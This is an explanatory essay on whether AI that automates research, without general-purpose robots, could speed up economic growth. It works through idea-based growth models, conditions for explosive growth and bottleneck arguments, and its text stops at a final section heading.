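# Could automating research without robots speed up economic growth?

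## The argument and the growth theory behind it

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Growth economists mostly attribute this to new ideas, such as better designs, recipes, software and ways of organising work. So far, people have had to find those ideas, and researchers are scarce. Artificial intelligence (AI) that did the thinking part of research might ease that shortage. Growth could then speed up even if people still did physical work such as laying bricks and stocking shelves.

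Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Everyone can use the same idea at once.
2. Lasting growth in income per person comes from new ideas.
3. New ideas come from research effort.
4. AI could multiply research effort, since so much of research is thinking.
5. Therefore growth could rise while manual work stays human.

Three serious objections apply to different premises. If research needs physical experiments, premise 4 is doubtful, because AI would multiply only part of the research effort. If new ideas have an economic effect only after somebody has built the equipment that contains them, premise 2 leaves out that step. And if automated research runs short of ideas, premise 3 holds only in a weak form, in which each extra unit of effort produces less than the one before.

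"Without robots" here means without general-purpose robots, which could do most of the manual work a person can do in ordinary surroundings. Laboratories would still have DNA sequencers, automated pipettes and other specialised equipment, including equipment that AI directs. Factories would keep their welding arms, and technicians and builders would still work with their hands. The restriction excludes machines that could build and staff the next factory, and so multiply without human labour. Excluding them could greatly reduce the effect on growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research and development (R&D) alone might or might not do so.

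Several heads of AI companies nonetheless expect research to be the main route. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett collect their views in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit the world, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI is more moderate. He thinks AI may spread throughout the economy as the transistor did, but he still names scientific progress as the largest effect.

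Erdil and Barnett report this argument but disagree with it. They think automating ordinary labour across the economy would be worth more, though they grant that a technology that automated R&D entirely, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) raises a different doubt. He calls an acceleration distinctly possible but expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, to slow it.

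### Ideas, capital and total factor productivity

An economy makes things with labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). A bakery with two bakers can bake more bread if it buys a second oven, but a tenth oven would add very little. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, the same diminishing returns apply to the whole economy, so accumulating capital cannot by itself keep income per person rising forever.

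Now suppose the same bakers, with the same ovens, make more bread because one of them has found a better method. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They measure TFP growth as the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Because nobody can count ideas directly, economists use the level of TFP, written A, as an imperfect stand-in for the stock of useful ideas. Jones points out that TFP also rises when workers move out of jobs that waste their talents, even if nobody has invented anything.

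Ideas can do what capital cannot because they are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built his theory of growth on this property. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced, an example of what economists call increasing returns to scale.

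Oral rehydration therapy shows the same thing. It is one of Romer's favourite examples, according to *Paul Romer*, a survey of his prize-winning work (Jones, 2019). Salts, a little sugar and water in the right proportions save children who would otherwise die of dehydration from diarrhoea. Somebody had to work out the recipe once, and it can now save any number of children, though each of them still needs their own salts and water.

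Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but one spreadsheet program can serve them all. This is the theoretical basis for premises 1 and 2, and it explains why a fairly small number of researchers, or of machines doing research, could affect everyone's income. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two per thousand people.

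### Romer's model: growth depends on the number of researchers

Romer's next step was an equation for where ideas come from. In his model, the number of new designs each year is

new designs = δ × H × A

where H is the human capital at work in research (roughly, the number of researchers, counting the better educated for more), A is the stock of existing designs, and δ is a constant. A appears on the right because researchers learn from earlier work. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer a century ago, since all the intervening solutions are there to draw on.

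Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × H. Doubling the number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate. If the world worked this way, the case for automating research would be overwhelming, because AI that multiplied research effort by ten would permanently raise growth from 1% to 10%.

Romer was open about the assumptions behind this result, and all three objections to automated research relate to them. His research sector uses only human capital and existing knowledge, so it has no laboratories or manual work. It produces designs for new capital goods, which a firm must manufacture before output rises. He also made new designs strictly proportional to A, and wrote that this choice makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the choice partly by arguing that recent history offered no evidence of shrinking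 research opportunities.

### Jones's repair: ideas get harder to find

Jones (1995) tested Romer's equation against historical data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The number of scientists and engineers working in American R&D grew from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. According to the equation, American TFP growth should have risen about fivefold, but it did not rise at all. TFP growth showed no clear trend in Germany either, and it drifted downwards in France and Japan as their research workforces expanded.

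The equation still doesn't fit the data when the four countries are combined to allow for ideas crossing borders, because the research workforce was growing in all of them. Some other force could have been slowing growth at the same time, but to hide an exponential rise in research, it would have had to strengthen exponentially at just the right pace. Jones reasonably found this implausible.

His alternative, which he developed in a companion article, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), keeps most of Romer's model and drops the strict proportionality. Economists call the resulting theory semi-endogenous growth. Its central equation is the idea production function, which gives the speed of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. With S for research effort, one common way to write it is

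growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^−β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, as when two laboratories race to the same discovery and the second adds little. A tenfold rise in simultaneous effort makes progress ten times faster if λ = 1, but only about 3.2 times faster if λ = 0.5.

The exponent β (beta) measures how steeply research productivity falls as technology advances. At β = 0, the equation is the same as Romer's. At β = 1, a doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can deliver. At β = 3.1, the same doubling divides it by about 8.6, so researchers must put in about 8.6 times the effort to keep growth constant. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help later researchers, but not enough to keep proportional progress as easy as before. When β is above 1, they make even the next fixed-size improvement harder to achieve.

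The long-run growth rate drops out of this equation in a few lines. Suppose technology grows at a steady rate, so that the left-hand side is constant. Then the right-hand side must be constant too. The term S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort. The term A^−β shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. The two have to cancel, which gives

steady growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of research effort ÷ β

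The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to research (r). It is the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort rises permanently by 1%.

In this formula, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. A country that doubles its research budget once and then holds it steady ends up richer than it would have been, but growing no faster. As long as people do the research, effort can't outgrow the population forever, because the share of people in research cannot pass 100%. Jones argues that better schooling doesn't remove this limit, because each improvement raises researchers' productivity only once, and years of schooling can't keep rising forever. The number of AI researchers, however, can grow as fast as people can build and improve computers, which is why premise 4 matters so much to the argument.

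Some economists did not accept the repair. In another group of models, which Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compares with his own, the number of kinds of product rises in exact proportion to population. Extra researchers spread out over the extra products, so research effort per product stays constant, and so does the growth rate. These models fit the historical record of steady growth while keeping Romer's equation within each product line. If they were right, AI that multiplied research on every existing product would raise the growth rate permanently. But they depend on two coincidences: the number of products must grow exactly as fast as population, and β within each product line must be exactly zero. Jones showed that if either condition fails, the model generally behaves like one of the older kinds or produces explosive growth.

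### A tenfold rise in research effort

A worked example shows how much β matters. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3.1 (close to the value of about 3 that Jones gets from aggregate American data), and TFP initially grows by 1% a year. By the steady-growth formula, research effort must then be growing at 3.1% a year. Now suppose AI permanently raises research effort to ten times what it would otherwise have been, and it then keeps growing at 3.1% a year.

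Growth jumps tenfold, to 10% a year. But fast progress uses up the easier ideas fast. By the time technology stands 50% above its old path, the A^−β term has cut growth by a factor of 1.5^3.1, or about 3.5, and growth is down to 2.8%. The decline continues until growth is back at 1%. At that point the A^−β term exactly offsets the tenfold effort, which happens when technology stands 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times above its old path. The equation Jones derives for this kind of transition also gives the timing:

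| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.1 |

About half of the extra growth fades within three years. But technology still rises by 64% over the first decade instead of 11%, which would be extraordinary by historical standards, and the eventual gain equals about 74 years of progress at the old rate. If β were 1 instead of 3.1, the lasting gain would be tenfold.

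The example assumes that AI can multiply all research effort by ten, including experiments. It also counts only TFP. In standard growth models, income eventually rises by more than TFP because better technology makes it worth investing in more capital, but people have to build that capital.

### Three meanings of "faster growth"

The tenfold example produces a one-time gain. Growth is higher for some decades, then returns to its old rate, and the economy stays richer than it would have been.

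TFP growth can stay at a higher constant rate only if research effort also keeps growing at a higher rate. In the example, if AI raised the growth of effort from 3.1% to 6.2% a year, TFP growth would settle at 2% instead of 1% and stay there as long as effort kept growing that fast.

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. This requires technology to feed back into research effort. Better technology raises output, which buys more computers, which do more research, and this feedback has to be strong enough to outweigh β. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two versions. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The second should not be read as a literal forecast, because something the model leaves out would prevent it.

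People arguing about AI and growth often have different versions of this claim in mind, and evidence for one version isn't evidence for the others. For example, if AI helps a laboratory find drugs twice as fast, that is evidence for a one-time gain, but it is very little evidence on whether the speed-up will continue to compound.

### Elasticity of substitution

How much AI can multiply research effort depends on how well plentiful thinking can make up for scarce laboratory work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, and users cut their use of it by 2% relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. If they cut it by only 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

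Dough and oven space have a low elasticity of substitution, unlike butter and margarine, which can replace each other in most kitchens. If a bakery gets a machine that makes dough ten times as fast but keeps the same oven, most of the extra dough will go unbaked. The baker can shape loaves that pack more tightly or switch to flatbreads that bake quickly, so output rises a bit before the oven limits it.

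If the elasticity is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for any shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however abundant the other becomes. Aghion and colleagues call this "weak link" production. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and dough and baking are equally important at the outset, the standard formula shows that ten times the dough with the same amount of baking gives about 1.8 times the bread. Unlimited dough gives only twice the bread.

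In research, thinking corresponds to the dough and experiments to the oven. With the same illustrative numbers, AI that multiplied thinking by ten would raise research effort only 1.8-fold. At β = 3.1, that would permanently raise the level of technology by about 21%, whereas the tenfold rise in total research effort in the earlier example would more than double it.

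## What growth models predict when only research is automated

The tenfold example assumed the rise in research effort. Growth models instead derive it from the feedback loop behind explosive growth, in which output funds the machines that find new ideas.

Human researchers aren't part of such a loop today, because population no longer grows with output as it did in the distant past. Trammell and Korinek point to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more output feeds more people, who have more ideas. Kremer used it to explain why the human population grew faster and faster over most of a million years.

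### When the loop overcomes diminishing returns

The simplest version comes from Aghion and colleagues. People make all the goods, machines do all the research, and a fixed share of output goes into new machines. With K for the number of machines, λ set to 1 and suitable units, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = K × A^−β

If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and in time the economy has 1% more machines and so 1% more research effort. But ideas are now harder to find, so each unit of effort achieves about β% less. If β is below 1, the extra machines more than make up for this and growth speeds up. If β is above 1, they don't, and growth falls toward zero when the population is constant.

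If β is below 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Output is proportional to A because the number of workers is fixed, so the growth rate of machines is A ÷ K (ignoring wear and tear). When this is multiplied by the growth rate of ideas, K cancels, leaving A^(1−β). Ideas must eventually grow faster than machines. If they grew at the same rate, A ÷ K would be constant and so would the growth rate of machines, while the growth rate of ideas kept rising, which is a contradiction. The square of the growth rate of ideas is therefore eventually greater than A^(1−β). So the growth rate of ideas rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling took ten years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years.

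Trammell and Korinek also allow for duplicated work, and find that growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research, r, are above 1. They take r to be about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone cannot produce explosive growth, or even keep growth steady unless the population is growing.

If the population does grow, automation has a lasting but modest effect on growth. Before automation, technology grows at r times the population growth rate, n. Afterwards, research effort grows as fast as output, which grows at the rate of technology, g, plus that of the population. So g = r × (g + n), which gives g = n × r ÷ (1 − r). At r = 1/3, automation raises technology's long-run growth rate from n/3 to n/2. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology would then grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

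The temporary effect could be far larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. Information-processing equipment takes less than 2% of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces), so spending on it could rise a long way before a shortage of people to build the chips held it back. The effect might also last longer in practice than in the model, because faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do production work too, although the economy would then have robots.

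### Would machines run short of ideas as fast as people?

The figure of 1/3 comes from a century of human research, and part of the decline in research productivity may come from the limits of human researchers. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two causes of the decline. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that new researchers have more and more to learn before they reach the frontier. An AI that could absorb much more of what is known might escape this. The other is "fishing out", meaning that people find the easy ideas first. AI might be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it would not change which ideas there are to find.

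Trammell and Korinek add reasons why r might be higher for machines. As research has expanded, it may have drawn in less able people, whereas an AI company can run many copies of its best model. The economists Ekerdt and Wu estimate that r would be about 3/5 without this decline in average ability. The penalty for working in parallel may also be smaller for machines, because investment in AI can buy larger systems as well as more of them, while each added human researcher is a separate brain that can communicate with the others only slowly.

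However, two things could limit how much automated research speeds up growth. Some useful knowledge comes only from making and using things, so even a large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate it. Research may also depend on experiments that have to be done one after another, in which case adding researchers raises growth only up to a limit.

The need for profit could also limit growth. Firms pay for research because they expect to earn money from an invention until someone else makes a better one, so they would earn little if inventions replaced each other almost immediately. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI speeds up the first stage of innovation while people still have to do the second. The faster the first stage becomes, the sooner a rival's invention arrives and the less reason anyone has to invest in the human stage, so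 AI could even lower growth. Governments could pay for the research instead, but in models of this kind extra research capacity doesn't by itself speed up growth.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have a truly explosive one. Which effect occurs depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured for machines that do research on their own across the whole economy.

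### Automating only part of research

Both results so far assume that machines do all the research. If they do only some of it, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks. When this elasticity is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that a one-time increase in the share of tasks that are automated raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate also rises, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

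At an elasticity of exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, partial automation can be enough for an explosion. If machines do a share f of research tasks, the condition is

f × r ÷ (1 − α) > 1

where α is capital's share of income in ordinary production. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for capital deepening. Better technology makes it worth installing more equipment, which raises output again and pays for more research machines. With α at 0.4, an initial 1% gain in output eventually becomes about 1.7%. (The last step of the published proof was wrong. Trammell supplied a correct one, and Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT.)

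At the economy-wide value of r, this condition fails even if machines do all the research. The result changes in models that treat AI's own technology separately, because relative to the effort spent on them, software and chips have improved much faster than technology in general.

### Software, chips and general research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with four sectors, three of which do research. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, chip research increases the amount of computing a dollar buys, and general research covers everything else that raises productivity, from drugs to factory methods. The fourth sector produces goods and services. AI can do some share of the tasks in each sector, and the economy spends part of its output on chips.

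To see when growth becomes explosive, suppose the economy gets 1% more AI labour, and write f for the automation share in each sector.

- In software research, effort rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually becomes f_S × r_S per cent better. The same chips can then do more AI work.
- In chip research, the same steps make chips f_H × r_H per cent better.
- General research raises technology by f_A × r_A per cent. Output rises by that amount divided by 1 − α, and the extra output pays for more chips.
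- In production, AI labour raises output directly, by f_Y per cent once capital has adjusted, and this also pays for chips.

Better software, better chips and more chips all add to AI labour. If together they add more than the 1% that started the process, the next round is bigger than the last. Growth is therefore explosive if

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A ÷ (1 − α) + f_Y > 1

The calibration puts r_S at about 1 and r_H at about 5, using the historical record of each field. For general research the whole coefficient is 0.53, which is what an r_A of 0.32 and an α of 0.4 would give. So the condition becomes

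f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Setting f_Y to zero leaves production entirely to people and existing machines, which is the case of automated research in its pure form.

| Research tasks that AI does | Left-hand side | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All general research | 0.53 | Not explosive |
| All software research | 1.00 | At the threshold |
| 20% of chip research | 1.00 | At the threshold |
| About 15% of all three | 1.00 | At the threshold |
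| All software and all general research | 1.53 | Explosive |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's coefficients and are not published results (the 15% is 1 ÷ 6.53). *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists for general readers, gives a threshold of 13% for equal automation in all four sectors. It also puts the effect of automating a chip-research task at about ten times that of a production task, but the paper's coefficients imply five times.

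In this model, AI that did all the world's medical, chemical and agricultural research, but none of the research on AI itself, would not set off explosive growth, because nearly all of the feedback loop's strength comes from chips and software. General research still matters, because it and production are the only two ways cheaper AI can raise output. If AI did nothing except improve AI, software would get much better, but the economy would not produce more of other goods, such as bread.

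The coefficients show how weakly output can respond to growth in AI labour. If AI did 5% of general research and no production, a millionfold increase in AI labour would eventually raise output by a factor of only about 1.4. If AI also did 5% of production tasks, output would rise 2.9-fold. In the equations, an explosion in AI labour does lead to an explosion in living standards, but only after AI labour has grown so much that other limits would probably come first.

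### The six-year simulation

The paper by Davidson and colleagues includes a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. They calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, but their column calls it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

In the simulation, AI also does 5% of production, so this isn't a pure case of automated research. The production work needn't involve robots, since much of production is office work. Including it makes little difference to whether growth explodes, because the left-hand side of the condition is 1.33 with production automation and 1.28 without it. Without it, growth would presumably explode later, since less of the gain from AI would reach output.

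Davidson and colleagues say that if the loop only just crosses the threshold, many decades may pass before output heads towards infinity. As a simple illustration, suppose the growth rate starts at 2% a year and is proportional to A^x, where x measures how far the loop exceeds what it needs. If x is 1, the growth rate doubles to 4% after 25 years and becomes infinite after 50. If x is 0.1, growth is still "explosive", but the rate takes 250 years to double, so people living through it would hardly notice.

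The starting growth rate matters as much as x. If x is still 0.1 but growth starts at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the equation reaches infinity in ten years instead of 500. AI's inputs are growing at roughly that pace. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. These fast rates probably explain much of how the simulation gets to six years, and they make the result depend heavily on those trends continuing.

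The effect of automation also grows steeply near the threshold for explosive growth. When AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, long-run growth doubles, and at 13% it becomes explosive. Since nobody can measure automation shares to within a few percentage points, it would be hard to tell in advance whether an economy's growth would double or become explosive.

### What the explosion condition takes for granted

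Automated research still needs manufactured chips. In the model, the economy pays for them out of output, and more spending brings more chips. In reality, people have to build the chip factories, power stations and data centres, and they would still have to without general-purpose robots. Davidson and colleagues list physical limits on building computing capacity among the factors that will determine whether and how fast growth takes off. Software research can partly get around these limits by getting more work out of existing chips, but on its own it only just reaches the threshold, so it would fall short if its returns were any lower.

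Returns to chip research also have to stay as high as they were in the past. If the return, r_H, were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to do about 40% of the tasks in all three research sectors, up from 15%, and automating chip research alone would only just reach the threshold. Trammell and Korinek, who also use a figure of about 5, point out that it assumes advances in other industries contributed nothing to progress in chips. If advances in lasers, optics or chemistry did contribute, the true return to chip research is lower.

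The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that no human task can become a bottleneck, though an extension in the paper relaxes this. History gives some reason to doubt that a threshold of 15% is high enough. Aghion and colleagues list research tasks that machines have already taken over or sped up, including typing, library searches, data analysis and genome sequencing, yet growth has not exploded. These tasks may count for less than their number suggests, because the automation share in this kind of model weights tasks by their importance.

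Some problems lie in the structure of these models, not just in the numbers chosen for them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that models of this family measure research effort on a single scale of efficiency, so an AI that can do something new counts the same as a larger number of AIs that can't. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to the form of the equation, in which research productivity falls as a power of technology. Under this assumption, ideas become harder to find but never run out, so diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. The formula is convenient, but there is no evidence that it holds in reality. If the stock of possible technologies is finite, β would eventually rise without limit and growth would end.

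Nobody has directly estimated the whole condition either. The calibration combines returns measured separately in different fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI that improves AI, lists as future work both estimating the condition with economic feedback and measuring the returns to research when effort is not growing at its usual steady pace. The second measurement matters because a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would take research effort as far from its usual pace as it has ever been.

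Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds for the separate loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It estimates that software has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself and chip technology about 65%. The software estimate is consistent with a model that puts software exactly at the threshold, but it is hardly independent support, because the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the paper's four authors. Forethought gives the highest odds, about 80%, to a loop in which AI helps to produce more chips, which goes beyond research.

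### A century of progress in ten years

Growth can be extraordinary for a while without being explosive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask whether AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They assume a path for AI research effort, so they don't need a feedback loop through the economy. They then put that path into the idea production function and calculate the effect on TFP.

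With λ set at 0.75 and β at 2.4, their ratio r is about 0.31. Ordinarily, research effort grows by 4% a year and total factor productivity by 1.25%. To fit a century of this progress into ten years, research effort would have to roughly double every year.

In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, starting when AI contributes as much thinking to research as all human researchers do. From that point companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, but algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing available for running AI doubles each year. Together, these gains increase AI research effort about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage gives ten billion-fold for what appears to be the same scenario, but the TFP calculation uses the smaller number.) MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort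 was growing 25-fold a year or more when they wrote.

After ten years, TFP is about 50 times its initial level, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the same equation continuously gives about 33 times, or 280 years. Because r is well below 1, this rapid growth would not sustain itself. TFP would be growing by about 50% a year at the end of the decade, but if research effort then stopped growing, the equation implies that TFP growth would fall below 4% a year within another ten years.

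This prediction depends on whether efficiency gains count proportionally as research effort. A millionfold gain in AI efficiency might not be equivalent to a million times as many researchers. The scenario also assumes that people build enough chips, or good enough ones, to increase computing a thousandfold within ten years, but computing could hit limits well before that.

In a footnote, the paper tests a less favourable equation that Trammell suggested. It drops the assumption that ideas become harder to find, but makes growth rise only with the logarithm of research effort. An AI workforce would presumably do the parallel work first and then have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold rise in effort increases TFP growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year.

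That is only slightly above the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse were looking for, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also become harder to find. The case is weaker than the final growth rate suggests, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6%, which amounts to 70 years of ordinary progress rather than 100. The same ten million-fold increase therefore produces either about three centuries of progress or less than one, depending on whether the model uses an exponent or a logarithm. The two can barely be distinguished using historical data, since human research effort has never grown nearly so fast.

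MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider physical work. Thinking gets a weight of 0.7 in research effort, based on labour's share of American research spending, and laboratories, equipment and manual work get 0.3. If the physical part does not grow at all, a tenfold speed-up needs 3.7 times as much thinking as before, and the thinking has to grow 43% faster to sustain the speed-up. In the fivefold scenario, the equation then puts TFP after ten years at about 8.4 times its initial level, equivalent to 170 years of ordinary progress.

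Even after such allowances, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones much better, and that people could move into laboratory work. They also argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slow fields such as drug development. This last argument is weaker, as they admit in a footnote, because a sector whose productivity rises quickly can shrink as a share of the economy.

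The mathematical version with physical inputs again sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so unlimited progress is possible even if the laboratory never expands. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only about 3.3-fold, far less than the roughly thousandfold rise needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

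## Models in which unautomated research tasks limit the gain

That 3.3-fold limit comes from splitting research into just two inputs, thinking and physical work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, splits it into many tasks, which makes it possible to work out how the limit moves as AI takes over more of them. He is an economist at Northwestern University and one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion. (The other is Charles Jones.)

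In Benjamin Jones's model, the speed of progress in a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, on how productive machines are at those tasks, and on the strength of bottlenecks. "Machines" covers all research equipment, so a telescope counts as well as an AI. A parameter called θ (theta) sets the strength of bottlenecks, by fixing what kind of average turns the output of the separate tasks into research effort:

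research effort = (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)

At θ = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so a machine that is infinitely productive at some tasks makes research effort infinite. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), so research effort stays finite as long as the output of the other tasks is finite. Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

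The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 ÷ (1 − θ), so it is 0.5 when θ = −1. The bakery example, in which unlimited dough only doubled the bread, used this value.

Jones also warned in the talk against reading too much into AI's exam results. An exam mark is an ordinary average, so 98% is excellent, but a rocket may not fly if only 98% of its parts work.

### What infinitely productive machines would add

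Jones considers a laboratory with a fixed budget. At the outset it spends a third of the money on machines and other non-labour inputs and two thirds on people, which is roughly the split in American and other rich-country statistics. Once a machine is infinitely productive at a task, that task costs nothing, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the others. His results for this extreme case all follow from one rule:

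speed-up = (1 ÷ remaining share)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

The remaining share is the fraction of the original budget spent on tasks that have not improved. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 2.

If every existing machine task becomes infinitely productive, the remaining share is the two thirds that was spent on people, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the remaining share is 5/6 and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.44.

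Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Suppose all the machine tasks are infinitely productive and AI also takes over 25% of the human tasks. The share left to people falls to 1/2, and progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, that share falls to 1/15, and progress can be at most 225 times as fast.

The table repeats these cases for two other elasticities. Jones published the figures in the 0.5 column, and the rest apply his formula.

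| Tasks at which machines are infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.8 |
| All existing machine tasks | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.9 |
| All of these and 25% of human tasks | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| All of these and 90% of human tasks | 48 | 225 | about 8,300 |

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the figure in the second row from 2.25 to 3.9 and the figure in the last row from 225 to more than 8,000. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 70% of human research tasks at an elasticity of 0.3, about half at 0.5, and a quarter at 0.7.

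Automating more research tasks does little by itself if the machines are mediocre. In one of Jones's examples, machines start out doing half of all research tasks and then take over the rest, without becoming any better on average. Progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. The gain is much larger when machines both take over more tasks and become more productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

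### How far to trust these numbers

The main evidence for θ = −1 comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in the people who worked on each project. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which supports the idea that weak contributions hold a project back. Jones says the same principles apply to machines, but the study only compares people with other people. It doesn't measure how well abundant machine thinking can make up for scarce laboratory work.

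Jones also appeals to history. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes also improved enormously on human eyesight without causing explosive progress in science. These examples count against a high elasticity, but less than they seem to. If ideas have been getting harder to find, progress could have stayed steady despite much better tools, even without bottlenecks. And, as Jones admits, it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

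Part of the gain in Jones's model comes from hiring. In the 2.25-fold case, free machine work accounts for a factor of 1.5, and spending the machine budget on salaries adds another factor of 1.5 by hiring 50% more researchers at the same wage. One laboratory can do this, but if all of them tried at once, they would bid up the pay of much the same people, and the speed-up would be closer to 1.5. Jones defends the assumption of fixed wages by noting that R&D makes up only about 3% of the economy, which is fair if laboratories can recruit from outside research.

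The speed-ups are also temporary, for the same reason as in the tenfold example. At β = 3.1, permanently making research 2.25 times as productive would eventually leave technology about 30% above its old path, and a factor of 1.44 would leave it about 12% above. A single improvement in AI would therefore not keep growth at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%. Jones points out that even this modest acceleration would matter if it lasted, because living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

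The limits differ between fields. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up drug development and particle physics much less than pure mathematics and software design, which he expects to speed up enormously because they consist almost entirely of thinking. He adds that the fast fields can't simply make up for the slow ones, because the economy has bottlenecks too, and he calls this the "double bottleneck". For example, as computers became cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things like restaurant meals, which cooks still make much as they did 50 years ago.

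### Infinite software and a 2% gain

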